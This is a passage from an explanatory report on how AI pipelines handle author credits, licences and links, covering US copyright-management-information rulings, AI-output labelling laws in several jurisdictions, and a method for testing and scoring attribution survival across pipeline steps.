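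His distribution claim failed too, because Meta had used the stripped models only internally. The court defined distribution as a transfer to the public by sale or other change of ownership, or by rental, lease or lending. He may amend both claims, so the ruling isn't final.

The side-effect reasoning fits a tool like Trafilatura, which leaves out links and metadata by default. It fits less well where a developer has written a rule to delete credits, as in the commercial extractor described by Akbiyik and colleagues. A court would find it hard to call that deletion a side effect. But the designers were still trying to clean up text, so a copyright owner would also have to connect the removal to infringement.

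This creates an awkward incentive, since a builder who never thinks about bylines may be safer than one who decides to leave them out.

### Claims about what a model produces

*Doe v. GitHub* is the first major appeals court decision on copyright management information (CMI) and AI output. Programmers who had published open-source code sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that GitHub Copilot reproduced their code without the names, notices and licence terms. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 16 September 2026.

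The plaintiffs had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But Miller (2026), writing for all three judges in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, found no removal in what they described. By their own account, Copilot predicts the most likely continuation from patterns learned in training. The court concluded that it creates "new works that never contained that information" rather than deleting the author's name from an existing copy.

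The programmers' second theory was that the companies removed the notices while preparing the training data. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court refused to consider this theory because the programmers had forfeited it by not raising it properly in time. The Ninth Circuit therefore hasn't decided whether stripping notices during training preparation is unlawful.

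#### Whether the copy has to be identical

The programmers had originally lost on another ground, because the trial judge, Jon Tigar, applied an identicality requirement. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that the work missing its CMI must then be identical to the original. Under this rule, Copilot could reproduce a function, rename one variable and avoid liability under section 1202.

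District courts had disagreed about this requirement, and Tigar sent the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case went further. The dispute had narrowed by the time of the hearing. In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers argued that the companies had conceded the only issue on appeal by now treating identicality as a factor in the evidence rather than a requirement.

The court moved the test away from how closely two works match. According to *Doe v. Github* (2026) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which quotes the opinion, claimants must allege that someone removed or altered copyright management information (CMI) from a copy of an existing work, not just point to a similar or derivative work that lacks it. CCIA adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

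An identical output isn't enough on its own to prove unlawful removal. The programmers lost even though they alleged "identical copies" and gave examples they called "essentially verbatim". An output with a few changes may still lead to liability if other evidence shows that the work came from a copy whose notice somebody deleted. CCIA represents technology companies and supported the defendants, so it had little reason to exaggerate the legal options still open to programmers.

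The ruling seems right about Copilot as the complaint described it, but it leaves a gap. A reader who receives 50 lines of someone's code without a name does not learn who wrote them, whether software deleted the name or never generated it. After this decision, the code's owner would have to rely on ordinary copyright or the licence. The programmers' case still includes two claims for breach of contract.

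#### The briefs for each side

The Authors Guild joined the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an association of scientific publishers in a brief supporting the programmers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The main argument for that side is that section 1202 never mentions identical copies. If the law required an identical copy, an infringer could avoid liability by deleting the author's name and making a trivial change, and AI systems make such changes automatically.

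The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Public Knowledge filed a brief on the other side in July 2025, arguing that Congress hadn't created a general right of attribution and that the court shouldn't invent one. Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on EFF's behalf in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describing it as a defeat for an attempt to expand a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

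CCIA (2025) and the Chamber of Progress, another technology group, warned the court of a "dangerous super-copyright". They were concerned that any output resembling an older work could lead to a claim with large fixed damages, even if it copied too little to infringe. Authors Alliance and a group of law professors also filed briefs, and a trade association for app developers filed one supporting neither side.

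In *Beyond Infringement*, a student note published in the *Stanford Law Review* before the ruling, Bersh (2026) also favoured an identical-copy rule, partly because she thought the intent requirement did too little to limit claims. The 2026 cases suggest that it does more than she expected, since the claims against Meta, Shutterstock and Al Jazeera failed on intent.

The authors' groups make a good point that a strict identical-copy rule would have been too easy to avoid with trivial changes. EFF's side has the better argument about the word "remove", which normally implies that something was there before. The Ninth Circuit's test accommodates both points, but outsiders will find it difficult to use because most evidence of what happened to a copy is in a company's private logs. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the test.

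### When a web address counts

A source link has much weaker legal protection than a byline. On 27 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set out when a web address can be copyright management information (CMI).

Emmerich Newspapers, which publishes more than 26 local publications, sued Particle Media, whose NewsBreak app collects news from other sites. Between 2019 and 2021, the Android app showed the full text of some Emmerich articles under NewsBreak's web addresses, which Particle blamed on a glitch. The headline, photograph and text remained, but according to Emmerich the rest of its identifying information was gone. A court had held that this full-text display infringed copyright. The new question was whether replacing Emmerich's web addresses with NewsBreak's also removed copyright management information (CMI).

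The lower court had said that web addresses can never qualify, because they only tell a computer where to find something. Higginson (2026), in *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, disagreed, though not by much. The court left the possibility open but required an address to clearly convey the information listed in the statute. He considered each part of an address separately:

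- **The domain name** can't qualify by itself. One of Emmerich's domains matched the name of a newspaper, *The Press Register*, which had transferred its copyright to Emmerich and so was no longer the owner.
- **The words after the domain** might count as a title. The example was "jonestown-studies-speedbumps-safety-concerns". The court had held in 2020 that the name of a PDF file can be CMI, so it didn't rule this out. But many such phrases don't match the headline, and YouTube's addresses are random characters.
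- **The address as a link** might count if it leads to a page displaying CMI, such as a page of copyright terms. An article's own address doesn't qualify merely because it leads to the article.

The trial court must now consider whether the domain matches the copyright owner, whether the copyright covers individual pages or the whole publication, whether the address is stable, and above all whether the address's purpose is to communicate a copyrighted work. Emmerich registers each newspaper by the month rather than by the article, which counts against it.

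The court also declined to say whether deleting an address that qualifies as copyright information would be unlawful. Particle warned that if it were, everyday link shorteners would violate the DMCA. EFF argued more broadly, in a brief supporting Particle, that most authors and readers wouldn't rely on an address to learn a work's title or owner. The court quoted this argument with approval.

Tushnet, in *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test*, thinks routinely removing addresses shouldn't trigger section 1202, even if some of them are copyright management information. She compares this to the cases on photo metadata. Her comparison seems right for a summariser that strips all links from its input, and the court in *Beaulier* would probably reach the same result.

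A publisher can strengthen its legal position without waiting for more cases. A web address ending in "kelp-returns-to-sorrel-bay" at least matches the kelp article's headline. The licence link in the footer is more likely to count as copyright information, since it leads directly to the terms of use. Printing the author and licence in words next to the text is better than either, because nobody then has to argue about what an address conveys.

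### The treaty and European law

Section 1202 implements Article 12 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, a 1996 agreement overseen by the World Intellectual Property Organization. The EU's version is Article 7 of its 2001 copyright directive. The treaty and the directive both use the term "rights management information".

| | US: section 1202 | WIPO treaty: Article 12 | EU directive: Article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
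| Information covered | Any form, printed or digital | Electronic only | Electronic only, supplied by the rightholder |
| First state of mind for removal | Intentional | Knowing | Knowing |
| Link to infringement | Known, or reasonable grounds to know | The same, for civil cases | The same |
| Remedy | Fixed range of damages, among others | Each country must provide adequate remedies | Each member state must provide adequate protection |

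The difference between "intentional" and "knowing" could matter for pipelines. The *Beaulier* court found that Meta had grounds to know its conversion removed licence data but had not set out to remove it. A European court might hold that a developer who runs an extractor knowing that it drops bylines has removed them knowingly. This is a reading of the wording, not an established rule, and the owner would still have to show the link to infringement.

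That link may be easier to establish under EU law when the information removed is an opt-out. EU law permits commercial text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved the right, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable. A pipeline that strips such a reservation and passes the file to another company for training could conceal that the training needs permission. A tag like Beaulier's might therefore help its owner more in Europe than it has so far in the United States.

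### Moral rights

Moral rights belong to the author, even if a publisher owns the copyright. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors may claim authorship of their work and object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. These rights address missing credit more directly than section 1202 does, because an author doesn't have to show that anyone intended to remove a name.

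The United States applies moral rights narrowly. Its statute covers paintings, sculptures and similar visual art. A photograph qualifies only if the artist made it for exhibition and it exists as a single signed print or in a signed and numbered edition of at most 200. Neither Duarte's magazine photograph nor Lindqvist's article would qualify.

France gives authors a lasting right to respect for their name and work, and they can't sell or give up that right. In the United Kingdom, an author has to assert the right to be identified before relying on it, and the right doesn't apply to work made for reporting current events, so it often wouldn't cover a news report. British authors also have a right not to have someone else's work attributed to them, which could apply to an AI-written text published under Lindqvist's name.

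Moral rights, like copyright, protect the author's expression. A French publisher that translates the whole kelp article without naming Lindqvist would probably violate her right of attribution. A two-sentence summary in entirely new words probably wouldn't, since it uses only her facts.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine German song lyrics, but rejected a related claim about false attribution. The claim was that attributing altered lyrics to their authors had violated personality rights, which in Germany protect a person's name and reputation.

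### False attribution and trademarks

The remaining US option is the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which bans false statements about the origin of goods and services. An author might expect this ban to cover someone who publishes her article as their own.

In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court mostly ruled out using trademark law to demand credit for authorship. Dastar had edited an old television series about the Second World War, whose copyright had expired, and sold it as its own product. The court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever wrote the material in them. It reasoned that a broader reading would give authors a permanent right to credit that copyright law does not give them.

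Putting a publisher's name on something it didn't write can raise a separate claim under trademark law. A group of publishers sued the AI company Cohere in 2025, partly for inventing articles and presenting them under their brands. Judge McMahon, who had dismissed the Raw Story case, allowed the trademark claim to continue.

An AI company can face a greater trademark risk when its answers name the wrong outlet than when they name none. If an answer invents a kelp study and attributes it to *The Saltmarsh Quarterly*, the magazine may have a trademark claim because readers could think it published the false study. If the answer uses the magazine's real reporting without naming anyone, trademark law is unlikely to help the magazine.

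### The kelp article in a pipeline

The next table applies the US rulings to the running example. The middle column is a judgement about how strong a section 1202 claim would be, since courts have not ruled on most of these situations.

| What happens | Section 1202 claim | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| An extractor drops the byline by default, and a company trains a model on the text | Weak | Copyright, unless training is fair use |
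| A website deletes the byline and licence and republishes the full article | Strong | Copyright, because the use breaks the licence |
| A model summarises the article and credits nobody | Weak | Copyright only if the summary takes protected expression |
| A model translates the whole article and credits nobody | Uncertain | Copyright, and moral rights in some countries |
| A publishing template puts a staff byline on the article | Depends on intent | Copyright, because the credit is wrong |
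| An image server strips Duarte's metadata while resizing | Weak | Copyright only if the magazine lacked permission |
| A coding agent pastes Adeyemi and Roth's function without its notice | Stronger than in *Doe v. GitHub* | Copyright or breach of the MIT licence |

It is unclear whether the translation involves unlawful removal, because the Ninth Circuit said that a derivative work without copyright management information (CMI) isn't enough by itself to show a violation. If Lindqvist's name was on the page when the program fetched her article, she could argue that the program removed the byline from that copy before the model translated the rest. The magazine, or Lindqvist if she kept her rights, would have a simpler case under ordinary copyright law, since an uncredited translation breaks the licence.

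The same distinction applies to the coding agent. In *Doe v. GitHub*, the model generated code from patterns it had learned. An agent that opens the kelptools repository has both the original file and the licence in its workspace. If it copies 25 lines and leaves the notice behind, its log shows where the code came from. A company could reply that the agent never deleted anything, because the notice was in a different file. That may be right, but it is a weaker defence than the one available for Copilot.

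Retrieval systems and agents may therefore face more risk under section 1202 than models that answer from training, even though they are much better able to give credit. The fixed source fields recommended earlier for AI summaries would also reduce this risk.

A company building such software should also have someone read complaints about missing credits. The first complaint about a photograph that lost its credit may describe an accident. If the company then leaves the software unchanged and the photograph keeps appearing on sites without permission, the company will find it harder to argue that it had no reasonable grounds to know that removing the credit would facilitate infringement.

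## Laws that require marks on AI output

Copyright rules such as section 1202 protect information about whose work something is, while newer laws protect readers' ability to tell that a machine made or changed what they are looking at. A company that summarises Mara Lindqvist's article can comply fully with the newer laws without mentioning her, her magazine or the licence.

In the European Union, the duty to mark AI output deliberately focuses on how a system created the content, "not on who created the content", according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). To protect personal data, the Commission advises AI companies not to process information about the creator for this purpose. The companies also don't have to keep a full history of the content's origin and changes.

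### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act places separate duties on providers, which offer AI systems under their own names, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, and make available a way to detect it. Deployers must visibly label deep fakes and some published text.

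A magazine that uses a chatbot to draft summaries is a deployer. If it builds its own summariser and runs it under its own name, it probably becomes a provider too. It may then rely on a watermark from the company that supplies the model, but it remains responsible for the final output, even if a later step in its pipeline rewrites the text in house style and destroys the watermark.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That extension is now over, and it never covered visible labels. Text that a model wrote before August but a publisher releases later also needs a label if it falls under the rules.

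The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with €2 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small publisher with €4 million in turnover could face one of up to €120,000.

Much of what moves through a pipeline needs no mark, because the European Commission excludes source code, image captions and messages that only other machines will read from the marking requirement. A research agent's notes to an orchestrator therefore don't need a mark, but the report that reaches the user does.

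### Editing, translation and summaries

Article 50 exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input from the machine-readable mark. The Commission's examples include spellchecking, minor cropping, compression and AI translation. Summaries need marks, as do paraphrases that change style and meaning, and pictures whose meaning changes because objects have been removed.

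So a provider has to mark an AI summary of the kelp article but not a Spanish translation of it. The exemption is based on the assumption that translation doesn't change the meaning, but some of the AI-drafted Wikipedia translations did.

The photograph is harder to classify. Resizing it is exempt, and removing a buoy may be too if the buoy was clutter, but not if it marked a shipping lane. If the edit changes the picture's meaning, the magazine may also have to label it as a deep fake, because the legal definition covers objects and places as well as people.

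A different rule requires a visible label on AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including environmental protection. *The Saltmarsh Quarterly* would have to label an AI summary of the kelp article on its website unless a person had reviewed it and someone held editorial responsibility. The review must include at least fact-checking. If the magazine lets a model rework the summary after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

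A chatbot's summary that only the person who asked for it can see doesn't need this visible label, but a published translation might. The European Commission's examples of exempt text include a translation that a person has reviewed, which suggests that an unreviewed one needs the label even though it doesn't need a hidden mark.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

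### The EU code of practice

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June. The Commission and a board of member states confirmed in July that the code is adequate, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means and can expect more questions from regulators.

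Signatories mark images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF or Word with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens doesn't need one.

Signatories must normally offer detection free of charge, though they may limit access to plain-text watermark detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their watermark detectors work together. One option is to include an openly readable signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

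The code encourages companies to record the name of the AI system, the time and the type of edit, such as "object removal". That list doesn't include the original author. But IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reads the code as encouraging publishers who want to add richer information to put it in CAWG metadata, an addition to C2PA that can hold a photographer's credit. The magazine could therefore put Ines Duarte's name beside the AI mark in the same file.

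### California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* also took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment, AB 853, delayed it by seven months. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must offer a free tool for checking whether an image, video or recording came from their system. They must also put a hidden disclosure in such content and give users the option of a visible one. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

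The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't affect the summary or the translation of the kelp article. It covers the photograph if the picture editor used a large provider's tool and the edit counts as a substantial alteration.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will also require large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users about it and let them inspect it. Platforms may not "knowingly strip" such data or a digital signature from content, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

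This is the closest any of these laws comes to protecting a Content Credential, but it covers only "system provenance data", which the Act defines as data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. Duarte's name probably doesn't qualify. It may survive anyway, because a platform that deleted only her name from a signed manifest would break the signature. The magazine's own web server isn't a large platform, so it can go on stripping manifests.

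The rule is also awkward to follow when a platform resizes a file, because resizing invalidates a copied manifest. But platforms also have a separate duty to show provenance data, and the law lets them meet it by linking to the data or offering a download with the data attached. Either would avoid a false tampering warning.

LinkedIn shows a label and removes the manifest from the displayed image, a practice that looks risky under the new rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers downloaded files. AB 2713, a 2026 bill, proposed extending the ban to them (CalMatters, *AB 2713*).

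### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover the most types of content. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

China's measures require providers to add two kinds of label to AI content. People can see or hear the explicit label, which must also appear in files that users download or export. The implicit label goes in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a serial number for the content. People who post AI content online have to declare it. The measures set no fines of their own, and Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes that the authorities deal with violations under other laws.

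The summary and the edited photograph would probably both need labels. The translation probably would too, because the definition covers any text that AI generates and makes no exception for translation. But if someone copies the translated text out of its file, the copy loses the metadata label.

Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or supply tools for doing so, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains. The word "maliciously" matters for pipelines because an extractor that discards all metadata by default also removes the label, but it's hard to call that malicious.

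### India

India's rules came into force on 20 February 2026, ten days after the government announced them. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes as audio or visual material that appears real and that people are likely to take for a real person or event. The definition does not cover text.

Services that let people create or share such material must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. They must not enable anyone to change, hide or remove the label or the metadata, according to Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A service that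 fails these duties risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

Of the three kelp examples, only the photograph could fall under these rules. It probably doesn't, because they exclude routine and good-faith editing, which should cover removing a buoy to tidy a picture. Adding a kelp forest to a bare seabed would not qualify for that exclusion.

### The proposed US COPIED Act

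The United States has no federal equivalent. Three senators introduced the COPIED Act on 9 April 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. It doesn't seem to have advanced since, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require certain tools for creating or editing digital content to let users attach information about the content's origin and history. It would also ban removing or altering that information in some circumstances, according to The Lobby News' *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*. BillTrack50 adds that private parties as well as federal and state authorities could sue. The bill would be more useful to Duarte than the laws above, because she could attach her own record to a photograph and might be able to act if somebody removed it.

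### Whether an existing mark must be kept

For a pipeline, the most important question is whether a system that receives marked content must keep the mark when it transforms that content.

| Law | Must the mark be kept? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No express duty | Platforms are only encouraged to preserve marks |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign it | Metadata marks only, where technically feasible |
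| California | Not by AI tools; large platforms may not knowingly strip it from 2027 | Covers standard-compliant system data and signatures |
| China | No general duty found, but malicious removal is banned | Accidental loss is probably outside the ban |
| India | Services may not enable its removal | No text; routine edits excluded |
| COPIED Act | It would ban removal in some circumstances | Not law |

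Only the EU code deals directly with transformation. Signatories agree to keep existing metadata marks on material that their system transforms, and not to alter or remove them intentionally. They may still change a mark to keep it accurate, for example when a real photograph becomes an AI-edited one. It isn't clear whether "metadata markings" includes a camera's record on a photograph that no AI has touched, or only earlier AI marks, but keeping both would meet the commitment under either reading.

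Losing an old AI mark often does little harm under these laws, because the next system adds its own. If one model redraws a picture that another generated, readers can still learn that it came from AI. But the exemptions create a gap. Suppose a model writes a watermarked 300-word summary of Lindqvist's article, and a second company's system translates it into Spanish. Translation can destroy the watermark, plain text has no metadata, and the EU rules don't require the second company to mark a translation. The Spanish summary could then reach readers with no machine-readable sign that a model wrote it, although nobody broke a rule. If a magazine published it without review, the visible label would be the only remaining safeguard.

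### The objection that marks are fragile

The European Commission's code acknowledges that in most cases no single technique meets the legal standard. Under the code, marks should withstand ordinary changes, including word substitution, paraphrasing, screenshots and translation cycles. Present text watermarks fall far short of this, as OpenAI's synonym test showed. Regulators have responded by combining techniques, requiring regular testing and limiting the duty to what is technically feasible. This is realistic, but it means a company can comply even if ordinary rewriting often removes its text watermark.

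Deliberate removal is harder to deal with. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* points out that the code offers limited reassurance if someone strips the mark from a deep fake and spreads it widely. Signatories must forbid tampering in their terms of use, but this is unlikely to deter someone who makes deceptive videos.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave a further gap. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected when a draft of the code dropped a measure for model-level marking. It argued that individuals could then use such models informally with no one in the chain obliged to mark the output. The final code only encourages model companies to build in watermarks. Article 50 covers complete AI systems released under open licences, but not a model on its own. California goes further. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle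 Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025) lists a provision in AB 853 that bars hosting sites from offering generative AI systems without the required disclosures.

These objections are convincing for propaganda and fraud but weaker for ordinary publishing, where most people have no reason to remove a mark and marks are lost because of software settings that somebody could change.

### The objection to labelling every light edit

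Regulators have mostly accepted that readers will learn to ignore a label if it appears on every picture whose colours a phone has corrected. The EU exempts standard editing, and California's disclosures concern content that AI created or substantially altered. India narrowed its definition after stakeholders raised concerns about the draft, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*.

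The exemptions may not reduce the number of marks much. A provider's software can't easily determine whether removing a buoy from a photograph changes its meaning. Under Article 50, providers can be fined for leaving out a required mark but not for adding an unnecessary one, so it is safer to mark everything. Claude's translations already carry a watermark, although the EU guidelines exempt them.

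Making labels more specific would help more than reducing the number of marks. Under China's national standard, a visible label can be as short as "AI", which doesn't distinguish a photograph retouched with AI from one generated by it. A label such as "A buoy was removed with AI; photograph by Ines Duarte" tells readers what changed and who took the picture. The EU code encourages providers to record the type of edit, so a publisher's software could describe the edit automatically, but the photographer's name has to come from the publisher's own records.

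## Testing a whole pipeline

A publisher can test whether its pipeline keeps authors, licences and links by running articles with known details through it and comparing those details with the output. If it also checks each field after every step, it can see where the losses happen.

### What published methods cover

No published method seems to do all of this. Among official bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest. Its report *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) explains how to test whether a watermark can be detected, how robust it is and how it affects quality. For metadata, NIST found that evaluators had only modelled possible harms. It called for quantitative tests of whether metadata works as intended, but didn't supply one. The metrics in the report's appendix measure how well detectors identify AI content, so they wouldn't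 show that Mara Lindqvist's name had been lost.

NIST has since drafted more general guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and sought comments on it until March 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, though a publisher would still have to decide which fields to measure.

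Researchers' audits each cover one kind of information. Jewitt and colleagues followed only licence notices from datasets to models to applications. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted files with known AI signals to social platforms and checked for AI labels 24 hours later, but did not record authors or licences. *ProvenAI* (2026) presents a tool that sorts retrieved documents into four categories according to their part in an answer. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, has the most useful layout, with a count of records at every step, but it tracks studies through a review and does not cover what happens to bylines when text is rewritten.

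### Defining a correct field

The tester should write down what counts as correct before running anything. For a pipeline that summarises articles, the rules might be:

| Field | Correct if |
|---|---|
| Author | Every credited author appears, as author of the original and not of the summary |
| Outlet | The output names the outlet that first published the article |
| Licence | The name and version match, with a link to the terms |
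| Article link | The link opens the original article |
| Source of a claim | Each tested figure leads to the article, and the record keeps the source the article gave |
| Changes | The output says that a model summarised or translated the text |

The last field doesn't exist until the pipeline changes something, so the tester can check it only from that step onwards. To check the other fields, the tester should look in the stored fields as well as the text, because a well-built pipeline keeps source details away from the model. At the final step, the tester should count only what a reader can see or open.

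Small differences in the scoring rules can change the results a lot. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the reference details of 931 papers. The author field counted as correct 90.7% of the time if only the first author's surname had to match, but 79.6% if all the surnames did. A third of the entries that failed the stricter rule left out co-authors. Another 27% differed only in formatting, such as accents or the order of a compound surname, so the program should standardise names before comparing them.

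### Building the test set

NIST advises developers of detectors to test on material that resembles what the tool will meet in use, including its languages. That applies here too, but a random sample of articles may contain too few of the difficult cases. The tester should add some and settle the right answers in advance:

| Difficult item | Right answer |
|---|---|
| No named author | "No author stated" |
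| Footer says CC BY-SA, hidden tag says CC BY | Both licences on record, with a flag for a person to resolve |
| Syndicated copy on another site | The original author and outlet |
| Article in another language | The original title, and the author's name in its original or standard Latin spelling |

The answer key needs an explicit entry for "none", because a blank author field could mean either that the article has no author or that the tester forgot to enter one. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) sets the same rule for records of synthetic speech, where missing parts stay marked as missing.

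Famous articles make poor test items, because a model may know their details from training. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, 92.7% of fields were correct for much-cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones. New articles are better, and invented ones like "Kelp returns to Sorrel Bay" are better still, if the tester can put them on a test website. Mixing the licences also helps, because a model then can't score well by always guessing the most common one.

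Developers inevitably tune the pipeline to items they have seen. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of items and a fresh one. Copies of the same article should go into the same set, so that the fresh set doesn't include articles the developers have already tuned the pipeline to handle.

### Saving every step

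For each item, the pipeline should save the fetched page, the extracted text and fields, the retrieved chunks, the full prompt, the model's answer and the published page. It should also log the time and the version of every model and program.

Saving each step's inputs and the system's configuration, as well as the outputs, makes failures easier to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 220 failures in three agent systems. An automatic investigator found the decisive step in 30% of cases when it could read the inputs and configuration, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs.

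Both figures are low because the investigator had to work out why a task had failed. A missing licence is much easier to trace, since a program can search each saved file for it. If the model's answer has no licence, the saved prompt shows whether the model received one.

### Counting what survives

The figures in this example are invented. A tester sends 240 articles through a pipeline. Of these, 200 have an author, an outlet, a licence and a link, and the other 40 have no named author. The table shows how many of the 200 still have the correct value in each field after each step.

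| Field | Fetched | Extracted | Retrieved | Generated | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 200 | 184 | 180 | 168 | 166 |
| Outlet | 200 | 198 | 198 | 190 | 190 |
| Licence | 200 | 142 | 138 | 132 | 130 |
| Article link | 200 | 200 | 200 | 188 | 186 |
| Average | 100% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 84.8% | 84.0% |

The licence survives in 130 of 200 items, a retention rate of 65%. Another 200 articles would give a slightly different rate, so the tester should report an interval. The Wilson interval suits yes-or-no results:

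interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here, p is the retention rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(0.6596 ± 0.0668) ÷ 1.0192 = 58% to 71%

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the more familiar interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a pipeline invented no authors in 40 items, that formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%. Wilson gives 0% to 9%, which better reflects the uncertainty in a sample of 40. Small groups within the set also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the set has only 20 non-English articles and half keep their licence, the Wilson interval is 30% to 70%.

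Both formulas assume the items are independent. Fifty articles from one website share a template and will probably lose the same footer, so testing all fifty reveals little more than testing one. A few articles from each of many sites make a better sample.

The average over the four fields looks high at 84%, but the pipeline loses or garbles one licence in three. The average also doesn't show how often the fields fail together. Suppose all four are correct in only 112 of the 200 items, or 56%. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar gap in real data, where 83.6% of fields were correct but only 50.9% of entries were correct throughout.

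Counting the losses at each step shows what to repair. Extraction accounts for 58 of the 70 lost licences, so a better model or prompt would barely help. The article links come through extraction intact, and 12 of the 14 lost links disappear when the model writes the summary. The publisher needs to save the licence before extraction and have a program insert the links.

The tester should compare individual items as well as totals. Generation appears to lose six licences in total, but the model may have dropped eight and correctly guessed two others. The tester could identify the guesses by checking the saved prompts.

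### Scoring invented credit separately

Each field that isn't kept should go into one of the other three categories: dropped, altered or invented. For the same 200 articles, the final results might be:

| Field | Kept | Dropped | Altered | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 166 | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| Outlet | 190 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Licence | 130 | 55 | 12 | 3 |
| Article link | 186 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

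"Invented" includes real names attached to the wrong work. Rao and Callison-Burch separate these from names with no source, because a real but wrong name suggests the system retrieved the wrong record. In their study, 10.1% of fields were missing, 1.8% were made up and 1.0% came from another work or version.

A single retention rate can improve even when a change makes attribution worse. Suppose a developer adds "always name the author" to the prompt. Dropped authors fall from 20 to 5, but invented authors rise from 9 to 20. Retention improves from 83% to 85%, even though the number of people wrongly credited more than doubles.

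The 40 articles without an author test most directly for invented names, because any author named in the output is wrong. If the pipeline names an author for six of them, its rate of invention is 15%, with an interval of 7% to 29%, compared with 4.5% for the articles that have an author. A test set in which every article had an author would probably miss this problem.

### Calibrating an automatic judge

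A program can score most fields by matching them against the answer key. Rao and Callison-Burch scored 93.6% of fields this way and gave only the rest to a language model. A language model judge is more useful for questions such as whether a summary credits a remark to the right speaker, but its mistakes distort the results, so a person has to measure them on a sample.

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 summaries and accepts the speaker's name in 690. A person then checks another 100, drawn at random (again, the figures are invented):

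| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Name is right | 57 | 3 |
| Name is wrong | 12 | 28 |

The judge accepts 95% of the right names, which is its sensitivity, and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the raw rate of 69%:

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

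= (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 60%

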